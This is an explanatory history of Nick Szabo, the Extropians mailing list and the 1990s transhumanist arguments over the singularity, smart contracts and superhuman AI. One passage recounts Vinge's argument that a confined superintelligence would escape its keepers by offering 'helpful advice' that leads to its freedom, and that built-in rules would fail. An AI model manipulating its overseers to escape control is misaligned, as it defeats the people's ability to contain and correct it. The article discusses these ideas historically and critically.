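# Nick Szabo, the Extropians mailing list and the 1990s transhumanist debate about AI

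## What was the Extropians mailing list, and who was Nick Szabo?

The Extropians list was a 1990s email discussion list. Its members talked about how technology might lengthen life, raise intelligence and take over some of the work of governments. Most were libertarians, and they held some form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed present human limits of lifespan, mind and body. They also discussed superhuman artificial intelligence, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them), space settlement, digital money and cryptography. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist now known for the idea of smart contracts, belonged to this circle and wrote for its magazine.

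The magazine *Extropy* came before the mailing list. Max More, who had studied at Oxford before moving to California for a doctorate in philosophy, edited it with his friend Tom Bell, who signed himself T.O. Morrow. *The Extropian Creed* (2000), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, dates the first issue to August or September 1988 and puts the print run at 50 copies. Bell coined the word "extropy" that year as a loose opposite of entropy. He and More formed the Extropy Institute in 1990, according to *Support our future*, the institute's 2006 closing letter. The magazine ran to 17 issues, the last in 1996, according to Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index of its contents.

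Perry Metzger, a security programmer, started the email list and soon turned it over to others, as More recalled in *Re: History/archive of list* (1996). Nobody seems to have recorded the exact start date. Hal Finney, a programmer who helped develop the encryption program PGP, recalled joining in August 1991, and in *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996) he estimated that the list was at or near its fifth anniversary. In 1999 More gave the start as "1991 or 1992". Finney's recollection rules out 1992, so the most precise date the evidence supports is "by August 1991".

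Traffic on the list rose and fell. It was nearly silent for a while in 1994, when the weekly statistics that Wilson (1994) forwarded to another list in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* showed 24 messages from 21 people. In a 1997 information sheet, *Extropy Institute information*, More promised newcomers a list that "boils over with lively discussion and debate on numerous topics". Members also met in person at the first Extro conference, held in Sunnyvale, California, on 30 April and 1 May 1994. Whitaker (1994), in *(Fwd) PARTY*, invited "Extropians, cypherpunks, and other fellow travellers" to a house in Cupertino the night before it began. The cypherpunks were programmers who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. They had their own mailing list, and Szabo was among the people who belonged to both.

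### The Extropian Principles

In July 1996 the list moved to a new server under a new administrator, David McFadzean. More used the occasion to post the group's statement of values for subscribers who had never read it. He sent out version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) on 25 July. Its five headings include Boundless Expansion, which meant seeking more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, and spreading into space. Self-Transformation meant moral, mental and physical self-improvement, through self-experiment if necessary. Under Dynamic Optimism, More asked for confidence that leads to action rather than faith that somebody else will solve the problem. Under Intelligent Technology, he urged members to use science to overcome biological and cultural limits.

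The last heading, Spontaneous Order, covered politics. A spontaneous order arises without a planner, and More's examples included biological evolution, ecosystems, the brain and the free market. He argued that market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather, so a committee of experts would always know too little to run an economy well. He inferred that power should be spread among many independent agents who deal with one another by consent, and he listed democracy among the systems that people were leaving behind. His reasoning follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose portrait appeared on a mock banknote, denominated in "hayeks", on the cover of the magazine's fifteenth issue.

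While rereading old messages in August 1996, Finney found that an early version of the Principles had neither Intelligent Technology nor Spontaneous Order. It had "Cooperative Diversity", which he thought might be a better phrase than "Spontaneous Order". He pointed out that everything that happens without a miracle is in some sense spontaneous, so governments could count as spontaneous orders too. His objection is fair, because More's version excludes the state only through a separate condition, that people take part voluntarily. Most of the principle's political content comes from that condition.

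More wrote little about artificial intelligence in the 1996 text. He included it in a long list of technologies that he expected to speed up change, alongside fast electronic communications and neuroscience. He expected people to end up "merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis", and he favoured developing powerful technologies carefully, as long as caution did not become a reason to stop. He did not discuss whether a machine might act against its builders.

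Outsiders found all this striking or absurd. The *Observer* put the Extropians on a cover in March 1995, and *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995) described them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" that wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. Goertzel, who knew several members, thought their combination of radical technological optimism and libertarian politics set them apart. He also wrote that they had no orthodoxy, and More introduced the Principles as attitudes that Extropians shared "to various degrees". We therefore can't infer the opinions of any subscriber, including Szabo, from the Principles.

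### Nick Szabo

Szabo earned a computer science degree at the University of Washington in 1989 and later a law degree at George Washington University. In *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, a Turing Church newsletter article, the long-time list member Giulio Prisco names him, Finney and the programmer Wei Dai among the experts who brought technical detail to the list's discussions of cryptography. *Digital Cash*, an online history, says he also moved to Amsterdam to work for DigiCash, David Chaum's electronic cash company, which fits a message to the Cypherpunks list in which Szabo gave a DigiCash web address for his essays. The message was about smart contracts, his best-known idea. These are agreements whose terms are built into software or devices, so that cheating becomes difficult and the parties depend less on courts and police. He set out the idea at length in *Smart Contracts*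 (Szabo, 1996), a partial rewrite of one of the four pieces he published in *Extropy*. At an Extropy Institute conference in 2001, he gave the example of a car sold on credit, whose key might work only while the buyer keeps up the monthly payments. In 1998 he designed bit gold, a digital currency without a central issuer, but nobody built it. None of this work is about artificial intelligence.

### Nanotechnology, uploading and the singularity

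List members used a shared vocabulary, much of it from books on More's recommended reading list. The engineer Eric Drexler wrote or co-wrote three of those books. Molecular nanotechnology is his proposal for manufacturing with machines that place atoms or molecules precisely, including machines that copy themselves. A few self-copying machines could become a great many without further human labour, a prospect that attracted people who hoped for abundance and frightened others.

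Uploading means running a copy of a particular human mind on a computer. More described it as a "migration of personality from biological bodies into superior embodiments". The economist Robin Hanson, another list member, treated it as an engineering problem in *If Uploads Come First*. He wrote that a model of a brain could be almost right and still fail because of a detail such as how hormones regulate emotion. He thought even an accurate upload would probably go mad without some connection to the world, though crude eyes and fingers might be enough to let it write novels or do mathematics for pay. Uploading mattered to the debate about AI because an upload would be a machine that thinks like a person, and people could make one by copying a brain without understanding how it worked.

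The list got the word "singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In March 1993, he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. The paper begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence ..." Vinge added, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

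Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

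All but the biological route depended largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computers over the preceding decades. He argued that minds greater than human would cause runaway progress, because they would speed it up and could create still more intelligent minds, each in less time than the last. Vinge credited the core of this argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Vinge called the event a singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

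He also described how the forecast could fail. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might be less powerful than the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress could then level off early in the new century because engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex chip design, leaving the world with some very powerful computers but no conscious machines.

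If the singularity was possible, Vinge thought that nobody could prevent it, since every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage and a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines confined and using their answers. Vinge doubted this would work, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. Given years of subjective time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He also doubted that building rules into the machine would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals. He had more hope for amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems there. But in *Technological Singularity*, a reworded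 version of the paper, Vinge (1993) conceded that amplified individuals could form "a rather sinister elite".

More's Principles use "Singularity" more loosely than Vinge did. They describe a future time when everything is so different, and changing so fast, that people today cannot foresee life beyond it. More attributed this expectation only to "some of us". For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and without it he expected only a "glut of technical riches". A century of very rapid but ordinary invention might therefore satisfy More's definition but not Vinge's.

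### What survives of the list

The list was private for its first five years. In *Re: PR disasters* (June 2000), a subscriber recalled that members had to agree not to store or publish other people's messages without permission. The subscriber guessed that the rule was meant to keep people from censoring themselves for fear that their words would later be used against them. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, mentioned employers in particular, and More confirmed that this had been one consideration.

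The policy changed with the move to the new server. McFadzean announced a public web archive on 25 July 1996, and by October the list's rules, reposted in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, included a warning that contributors should expect their postings to appear there. Volunteers now keep a copy of roughly 130,000 messages from 1996 to 2003. The official archive of the successor list, extropy-chat, begins in October 2003. The open record includes Finney's and More's exchanges of August 1996, so the 1998 start date given by some later writers is about a year and a half too late.

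Members kept private copies of many messages from before July 1996, although the list had no archive of them. More wrote in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* (1996) that "There is no archive for the first five years of the list," and Freeman judged that anything of value in those messages was "essentially lost". Within days, Hanson mentioned that he had many megabytes of old messages. He suggested that a volunteer gather such collections and their owners' permissions, then run a program to delete the words of everyone who had not agreed. More (1996), in *Re: Old Extropians Archives*, supported the plan and added that he had almost all of the postings, mostly on floppy disks. In June 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on AI risk, protested in capital letters at what he took to be the destruction of the early messages and compared it to the burning of the Library of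 Alexandria. More replied in *Re: Nextropians* (1999) that he still had practically everything and believed that at least two other people did too.

Nobody appears to have carried out the plan, and no bulk release of the early messages has come to light. Some early messages survive because members copied them to other lists. For instance, the Cypherpunks archive has the party invitation and traffic statistics from 1994, but neither contains any argument about AI. Finney wrote in August 1996 that he might repost some of the old messages, so the later archive is a sensible place to look for more.

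The gap makes it hard to support claims about who raised an idea first. The earliest open message on a subject shows that members were discussing it by that date, but they could have been arguing about it since 1991. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who read through the archive for *a double feature on the extropians* was surprised by how much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk "had already been covered in 1996". Because the archive starts in 1996, this is good evidence that the arguments are old, but it doesn't show who made them first. The lack of an early message from Szabo about AI also doesn't show that he had no opinion on it.

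Memory is unreliable, even when the witness is careful and the events are recent. In *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (November 1996), Finney told Yudkowsky that Vinge had invented the term "Singularity" in the novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Vinge's own 1993 paper quotes a recollection that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history in the 1950s, although von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technological progress. Dated publications are safer evidence, and all 17 issues of *Extropy* survive as scans. For Szabo before July 1996, the usable evidence consists of his *Extropy* articles, his essays and his posts to lists that kept their archives open.

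## What did Szabo write for the Extropians in the 1990s?

Szabo wrote for the Extropians about nanotechnology, space settlement, money, contracts and the value of inherited customs. Reboil's index lists him in four issues of *Extropy*: a forum on automated police (issue 12), an article on space (13), a set of forecasts (15) and an article on smart contracts (16). He also posted to the list and published essays online. No message or article has turned up from the decade in which he argued about superhuman AI, but the archive is large and could contain one. His later essay "The Singularity" is not evidence of what he thought at the time.

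### Messages to the list, July 1993

*Extropians Digest V93 #0394*, one digest from the list's private years that is available online, contains posts Szabo wrote on 15 and 16 July 1993. Another member, Elias Israel, had imagined powerful computers the size of red blood cells working inside the body, and asked how anyone could trust the software of machines with "such immense destructive power". "What destructive power?" Szabo replied. He thought that a single machine could do little, that most errors would be fairly harmless and that cell chemistry resists attack well. He suggested that engineers could test cell repair machines in other mammals first and add fail-safes against dangerous acts such as injecting poison into a cell. He compared the machines with the viruses used in gene therapy, which spread through human tissue without any fail-safe.

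That is a reasonable answer about accidents with a medical device, but it doesn't cover machines that copy themselves without limit or machines built as weapons. Hanson raised both in the same digest, when he asked members to name the biggest problems their favourite technologies might cause. His own suggestions included "grey goo" (self-copying machines out of control), "destabilizing weapons" and "insolent AI". So at least one member listed AI among the dangers by July 1993, three years before the public archive begins.

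Israel also asked how people would adapt to computers "too powerful to comprehend and too numerous to count". Szabo answered that the world already had them, as "libraries of idiot-savant alien software" that no single human could understand, and that people were nowhere close to having adapted. Of his known messages from these years, this comes closest to a statement about AI. But "idiot-savant" suggests software that does narrow tasks very well, and he was describing the present. He did not predict a machine with general intelligence, which could learn and solve problems across many fields.

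Szabo was unenthusiastic about wiring brains to computers. He wrote that our neurons probably work best with our fingers, voice and senses, so a direct connection wouldn't help much unless somebody redesigned the neurons. One possibility was a huge transplant of new neurons, trained to turn vague English questions into database queries. Vinge had been more hopeful about such links in his paper of that March.

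Szabo's other posts in the digest concern HEx, an experimental market in which members used an invented currency, the Thorne, to trade shares in one another's reputations. He told members not to take the game too seriously, but he complained that price manipulation had pushed several shares to more than 1,000 times their worth. If the supply of Thornes had to grow, he wanted it to grow by formula, for example in line with the value of newly issued shares. He was already looking for a rule to restrain a currency's issuer five years before he designed bit gold. Metzger, the list's founder, replied that the money supply did not need to grow at all, and that people needed reasons to spend and lend what they had. Szabo also wanted HEx to publish its accounts, since anyone could move Thornes between accounts without a digital signature or a public report.

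### Nanotechnology, space and the 1995 forecasts

Szabo and Israel took for granted in their exchange that tiny machines would work. In 1994 Szabo turned to the difficulty of building a "Drexler assembler", the self-copying machine on which molecular nanotechnology depends. Some people had compared the task with life's 3.5 billion years of evolution. In *Drexler Assemblers & The Origin of Life*, Szabo (1994) rejected the comparison because genetic evolution can't start until something is already reproducing. He proposed looking instead at the time between the first autocatalytic sets (networks of chemical reactions that feed back on one another) and the first thing that could copy itself.

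Szabo also had biological reasons for doubt. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, he pointed out that no bacterium is self-sufficient, since it depends on the food web around it. The simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which reproduces slowly. He suspected a basic trade-off between generality and speed. A machine that can use whatever it finds would copy itself slowly, and a fast copier would need a rich supply of ready-made ingredients. Drexler's diamond-like parts would make the search for a design easier by leaving engineers fewer possibilities, but Szabo thought there might be no working replicator among them. He said the trade-off was only probable, but if it exists, it would limit both the sudden abundance that many members hoped for and the grey goo on Hanson's list.

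Szabo nevertheless took Drexler's work seriously. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, he recommended Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* and argued that the study of technologies nobody can yet build deserved a place beside ordinary science and engineering, provided that people did not confuse it with them. His example was cryonics. Paying to be frozen is a bet rather like Pascal's wager, the argument that the chance of heaven makes belief in God worthwhile. Szabo wrote that the wager would look much better if he could read "the blueprints and spreadsheets for Heaven". Drexler's calculations gave cryonicists at least some blueprints to examine.

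In his space article, *Boundless Constellations*, Szabo (1994) applied the Extropian distrust of central planning to NASA. He traced the dream of living in space from the Russian theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who imagined vast "mansion-conservatories" in free fall, to Gerard O'Neill's 1970s designs for manufactured suburbs. Government agencies had failed to build even small, dependent stations. He thought the Shuttle and the planned Freedom station had missed their targets by a wide margin because they followed a single plan of "next logical steps".

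Szabo proposed splitting up the work instead. Each function would get its own constellation of spacecraft in the orbit that suited it best, as navigation and communications satellites already had. Several cheap craft would share a task that planners would otherwise give to one expensive craft. People would explore by telepresence, seeing and acting through insect-sized robots, which he expected to be cheaper and more effective than sending people in space suits. He thought the result would be a civilisation "far greater than that for which any human can plan". Szabo was applying More's principle of Spontaneous Order to the solar system, with robots extending the reach of human operators.

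Szabo was also one of seven people who gave long-range forecasts in issue 15, in 1995. The others were Drexler, More, the novelist Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge, Mark Miller and the futurist who called himself FM-2030. They estimated when people would achieve goals such as an indefinite lifespan and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. Drexler expected complete assemblers, uploaded minds and the revival of cryonics patients by 2026. None of these has happened, and doctors still treat revival as hypothetical. In a survey published in May 2026 and reported in the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*, about 28 per cent of more than 330 American physicians found it at least somewhat plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival in the future. Drexler's missed dates don't count against Szabo, whose doubts about replicators don't show which dates he chose himself.

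### Machines that enforce rules

The Extropians used "nanarchy" to mean automated police and defence. In 1994, issue 12 of *Extropy* printed a forum on it with contributions from Hanson, Finney, Szabo, Drexler and Dinkelacker. The subject raises the question of whether people should hand the enforcement of rules to machines, which later became central to arguments about AI. In *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, Hanson describes his part as an extract from an email debate with Drexler and others, in which he doubted some of what they expected from the transition to nanotechnology. His summary leaves out Szabo's side, so it does not show whether Szabo supported automated policing.

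Szabo did want machines to do a much narrower kind of enforcing. His article on smart contracts came out in early 1996, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Smart Contracts Described by Nick Szabo 20 Years Ago Now Becoming Reality* (2016). In a partial rewrite from the same year, he defined a smart contract as "a set of promises, specified in digital form", together with the protocols through which the parties carry them out. He called such contracts smart because they can do more than paper ones, and added, "No use of artificial intelligence is implied." His scheme therefore needed no machine with judgement, but we can't infer from this definition whether he thought AI was possible or dangerous.

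Szabo's example of a primitive smart contract was the vending machine. A customer puts in coins, and a simple mechanism dispenses the product and change according to the displayed price. In a fuller version of the example, he called this "a contract with bearer" because anybody with coins can take part. The seller doesn't need to know who the customer is or trust them to pay later.

A lockbox protects the coins. It doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking in costs more than the thief would gain. Suppose a break-in would cost a thief £80 in tools, time and risk. Robbing the machine isn't worthwhile if the box holds £50, but it is if the owner lets the takings build up to £200. Szabo wanted to extend this principle to all kinds of valuable property under digital control.

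Szabo called a lock proactive security because it makes a breach expensive in advance, whereas courts and police are reactive because they step in after someone has broken a promise. He thought good design could reduce the need for courts and police but not remove it. A smart contract should withstand careless vandals and people who would cheat for profit. He set aside attackers who would sacrifice substantial resources to do damage, such as an army, because ordinary contracts seldom face them. Anyone designing automated police or defences would have to plan for those attackers.

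Szabo listed four aims for the design of a contract:

- Observability means that the parties can see whether the others are keeping their promises.
- Verifiability means that a party can prove to an arbitrator that somebody has kept or broken the contract.
- Privity means that nobody gets more knowledge of the contract, or control over it, than they need to carry it out.
- Enforceability means that the promises hold, with as little outside enforcement as possible.

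These aims conflict. An arbitrator can't settle a dispute without seeing some of the contract, but each person who sees it weakens privity. Szabo hoped that cryptography would improve this tradeoff. With secret sharing, for instance, the parties can split the key to their documents into five parts so that any three rebuild it and two reveal nothing. He thought that with such designs, confidentiality would often be broken only in a dispute.

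He also warned that the software itself could be used to cheat people through "smart fine print", meaning actions that a program takes without a party's knowledge. A supermarket till might link customers' names to their purchases in a database without even the clerk knowing. His remedy was to show people what a contract does through clear pictures, such as an envelope for encryption and a seal for a digital signature. He conceded that other problems had no good answer yet, such as how to decide who can be trusted to vouch for the people who vouch for others' keys.

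The researcher Anders Sandberg told CryptoCoinsNews that list members had discussed using smart contracts to implement privately produced law, though he said he remembered little of the discussions. Someone could still consistently support smart contracts and be horrified by nanarchy, because a contract binds the people who agreed to it, whereas police enforce rules on everyone.

### Tradition and the limits of reason

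Szabo wanted to keep the old principles of contract law where they still fitted and build them into software, rather than design law from scratch. Near the start of the smart contracts article, he argued that people had developed contract law over many centuries, and that it might take centuries more to work out something as good by reason and experience alone. He drew on Hayek and on algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how much information and computation it takes to produce something.

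In *Objective Versus Intersubjective Truth*, Szabo (1998) turned this into a general defence of tradition. He argued that people's dealings with one another over many lifetimes produce rules that nobody could feasibly derive from first principles or refute. Properly testing a custom about marriage or child-rearing might require a trial lasting several generations, and the results would come too late for anyone who had to choose.

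Szabo thought some traditions might be easier to check than to invent, in which case social scientists could show why they work. Others would take too long even to check. Either way, he thought that when a theory contradicts a long-lived custom, the theory is more likely to be incomplete than the custom is to be wrong. He called radical plans to change culture "dangerously shallow", and cited the tens of millions of victims of the twentieth century's "scientific" ideologies. He held that gods are objectively imaginary, but that belief in them had spread because it stood in for knowledge gained over generations that people couldn't work out for themselves.

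This argument's weakness is that it protects bad traditions as well as good ones. Slavery also lasted for many generations, and on Szabo's account its critics could not have refuted it by reason. He acknowledged that traditions mix truth with the values of the people who passed them on, and he hoped scholars would find ways to separate the two, but he did not supply a method.

Szabo made an exception for radical new technology, such as the move of law and government from paper to computer networks, and medicine that extends life. Such changes force people to adapt their customs quickly, and therefore shallowly, even though they can't predict the consequences over a few decades. "Choose your poison," he concluded. This view is gloomier than More's Dynamic Optimism. It could also apply to AI, but Szabo did not apply it there.

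In May 1998, Mark Crosby recommended a related essay by Szabo to the list, "Commentaries on Hermeneutics", on the interpretation of texts and traditions. He quoted its praise of the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer as a defender of tradition. Daniel Fabulich (1998), in *Re: Hermeneutics (was Public Funding vs Free Inquiry)*, replied that this kind of philosophy was a problem for capitalism. He argued that no court can enforce a contract if the meaning of a text depends on the reader's background, or on anything other than the author's intention. He considered whether lawyers could avoid this problem by writing in a more precise language that only resembles English, and decided that this would not be enough.

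Smart contracts avoid part of Fabulich's problem, since a vending machine gives the same change to every customer, whatever their upbringing. But the parties can still disagree about what they meant the software to do. Szabo recognised this in 1996, when he wrote that designers had to communicate a protocol's meaning to the people it would bind.

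## What did the Extropians argue about superhuman AI?

The Extropians argued mostly about speed. Few denied that machines might one day be more intelligent than people, but members disagreed about whether the change would take hours or centuries, and whether anyone should hurry it. The best-documented debates took place in late 1996 and in September 1998. The record of the 1998 debate mentions Szabo only as someone Hanson invited.

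### Infinite computing power in four years

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, gave the list a short argument that computing power would become infinite. He took Moore's law to mean that computing power doubles every two years, and assumed that each doubling always takes researchers two years of their own time. Once the researchers are themselves computers, each doubling also makes them think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take half as much calendar time.

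The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run at double speed and finish the next in one year, the next in six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half the time left in the four years, so the total never passes four years. After ten doublings the computers are 1,024 times as powerful as at the start, and infinitely many further doublings have to fit into the remaining day and a half or so.

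Hanson replied on 17 November with two sentences. He wrote that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that it doubles every two subjective years. The second point matters more, because the sum depends on it. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, because researchers have used up the easy improvements, they need two subjective years, then four, then eight. But they also think twice as fast each time, so every doubling takes two calendar years and Moore's law continues. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work as the one before, the series still ends, but after eight years instead of four. So Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the work per doubling grows more slowly than the researchers' speed, and in 1996 neither man offered figures for that.

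Hanson had pressed another member, Dan Clemmensen, on a similar point that September. Clemmensen thought a superintelligence could improve itself in a way that people and companies can't, because it could understand and reprogram itself. Hanson asked why it would understand itself any better than we do, and added that understanding might not lead to much improvement. Clemmensen did have a point, since a program can alter a copy of itself, test it and discard it if it fails. But a program could be able to read its own code without understanding it. Szabo had told the list in 1993 that no single human could understand the software that already existed, even though people had written it.

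### Should anyone hurry?

Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity as soon as possible. Tim Freeman, who read the list only occasionally, objected in a private exchange, which Yudkowsky (1996) copied to everyone in *Interim purpose*. Freeman thought they should maximize the probability of getting there, even if that took longer. He wrote that nobody knew how to build a stable society of enhanced people, or even one stable enhanced person. He also passed on Drexler's remark that the sooner nanotechnology starts, the slower it will go, because early researchers would have only primitive supporting tools. Starting early could therefore also be the careful choice, since it would leave more time to plan between the first signs of success and the consequences.

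Yudkowsky answered that the fastest path was also the most probable one. If the singularity had not happened by 2035, he thought it never would, because he did not expect civilisation to hold together for long. The disagreement depends on how risky it is to wait, which Yudkowsky did not estimate, and how much preparation helps, which Freeman did not estimate. If each year of waiting carried a 1 per cent risk of ruin, ten years of preparation would reduce the chance of success by about a tenth, and would be worthwhile only if it improved the odds by more than that.

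They also disagreed about what would happen to people afterwards. Yudkowsky thought the Powers, a name from Vinge's fiction for superhuman minds, would be ethical, and was "more certain of that than I am of the sun rising tomorrow". He argued that they would use people as spare atoms, without even keeping backups, only if human survival threatened them and human life was meaningless. This assumes that life has a meaning that any sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise and respect. Freeman, who was not much worried about evil, feared coming back from cryonic suspension to find that he had nothing to contribute. He saw no important difference between being irrelevant and being dead.

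### "Singularity-worship"

By the end of November Yudkowsky was discussing how to present the singularity to outsiders. He wanted to leave out the word "Extropian" where possible, to promote the idea rather than "the cult phenomenon". On 1 December Damien Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist, suggested that "singularity" might be a poetic term, no more accurate than "sunrise".

The next day Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, took up a complaint by Anders Sandberg, who hated "this silly meme" and saw no more support for an inevitable singularity than for an inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat. Sandberg asked for a well-researched paper. Forste, who jokingly called the singularity "the Rapture", added that members disagreed about what it was and when it would come, and that even those who agreed on what it was disagreed about whether it would be good.

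The joke may have been several years old. Tim May, a former Intel engineer and prominent cypherpunk, recalled about two decades later that he had written a sceptical essay called "Rapture of the Future" for the list around 1993. The public archive can't confirm the date because the list was private then. When May recalled the essay, he also asked who would pay for the techno-Rapture. He said a leading chip factory had cost under $20 million around 1970 and now cost more than $5 billion, and argued that Moore's law had continued only because customers kept buying enough chips to pay for the next factory. If he was right, faster thinking alone would not keep Yudkowsky's doublings going. We don't know whether the 1993 essay made this argument.

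Yudkowsky replied to his critics on 2 December. He separated the problems people had to solve before the singularity from those they could leave until afterwards. He put the question of whether the Powers would be ethical in the second group, and his answer to it was "of course". He argued that people should make enhanced humans as soon as possible, "and they'll handle everything else". He ranked AI last among his practical priorities, after enhanced human intelligence, nanotechnology and faster computers, because he doubted that an unenhanced person could design one.

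His evidence came largely from differences between people. He had recently taken about fifteen minutes to fix and improve a program that had once taken him days, and he asked readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times. Sullivan asked how he knew that such differences could extend beyond humans. He drew an analogy with three programming languages in Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The second can compute things that the first can't, but the third, which would surpass the second, does not exist. By this analogy, a large gap between two human minds doesn't prove that there is another kind of mind above both. On 4 December, Yudkowsky quoted a member who raised a different doubt, that "intelligence" is a cluster of distinct skills. Yudkowsky agreed that people have different mental strengths and gave himself as an example.

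The critics also worried that believers would sit back and wait. Peter McCluskey found the opposite, writing that the more sudden the change, the easier it was to imagine one person determining whether future machines would be friendly or hostile. Sandberg guessed that 95 per cent of people would be frightened by that much responsibility and would ask politicians to make sure it never happened. McCluskey admitted that the idea made him more complacent about cryonics research, and Eugene Leitl replied that this showed the harm was already done.

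Eight months later, Yudkowsky (1997) conceded the point in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*. A professor who was breeding more efficient chickens had read Yudkowsky's essay on the singularity and wondered whether to retire, because he thought everything he did would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky talked him out of it, then asked the list how to present the idea without having this effect.

### The 1998 discussion of Vinge

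Hanson thought discussion of the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. In August 1998 he announced that he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular, in up to 1,500 words each (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists Szabo, Drexler, Finney and I. J. Good among the invitees. Szabo did not send comments, but thirteen people did: Benford, Bostrom, Brin, Broderick, Chislenko, Hanson himself, McCluskey, More, Nielsen, Porter, Sandberg, Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion on the mailing list followed from 6 to 20 September. Hanson later picked out fifteen posts from that discussion. None are by Szabo, though he could have written one that Hanson left out.

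The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people were using the word "singularity" for at least three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would appear, and that nobody could predict what came next.

Many of the commentators attacked the claim about prediction. Finney's answer, first posted in July, began with the common comparison between humans facing posthumans and insects facing humans. Insects don't understand anything, he wrote, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world, which often works on us well enough for their purposes. A butterfly sensibly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and lice and cockroaches live off people successfully. So humans might correctly predict the few things about posthumans that mattered to humans, without following posthumans' thoughts. This is a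 good reply to the claim that we could know nothing about posthumans, but it is less reassuring about survival, because a butterfly's instinct to avoid large animals doesn't help it when someone ploughs up its meadow.

After Vinge conceded some points, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* on 7 September that the main issue was now timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of technology might produce superhuman machines and a world we can't picture. Vinge expected such machines within decades, and the transformation within a few years of their arrival. Hanson took him to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase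 in the rate of progress.

Finney replied that computers might so far have made up too little of the world's total thinking power to matter, but that they would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then, total computing power would double only about every two years at current rates, which might be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

Max More thought human-level AI would come but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". People already have human-level intelligence, he wrote, and they have not found out how to make themselves much smarter. He also argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies.

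Hanson also returned to Yudkowsky's four-year calculation, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, and now offered evidence against it. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. He also did not expect that doubling the number of computer researchers next year would halve it. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation to illustrate feedback and that it was not plausible as a forecast. He still thought feedback would make progress explosive. He believed that with a Manhattan Project and enough computing power, he could build a mind with transhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Less than two years earlier, he had doubted that an unenhanced human could design an AI at all.

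Hanson said Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth, by which he meant sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy. When Yudkowsky named Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec as allies, Hanson asked why he could find no coherent published analysis supporting the idea. Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2008.

Vinge would not commit to a precise position. On 16 September he reduced his concept to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than past advances. He thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome and no singularity at all the second most likely, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman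 minds. On 27 September Hanson explained that he had never said the singularity wouldn't happen, only that its supporters had not clearly explained what it was or argued for it coherently.

### A century and a half to fast growth

Hanson (1998) had already made his own estimate in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, where he asked what it would take for the world economy to grow explosively. Bostrom (1998) told the list about the new paper in June 1998, in *Volume 2 of the JTH!*.

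The paper treats growth as a matter of investment. While good projects are scarce, better technology mainly persuades people to invest a larger share of their wealth, and returns stay close to the level that human impatience demands. Once people are investing nearly all they can, better technology raises the returns themselves and growth can take off. With Hanson's standard values, total growth is

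growth = s × (p − n) / (i − s)

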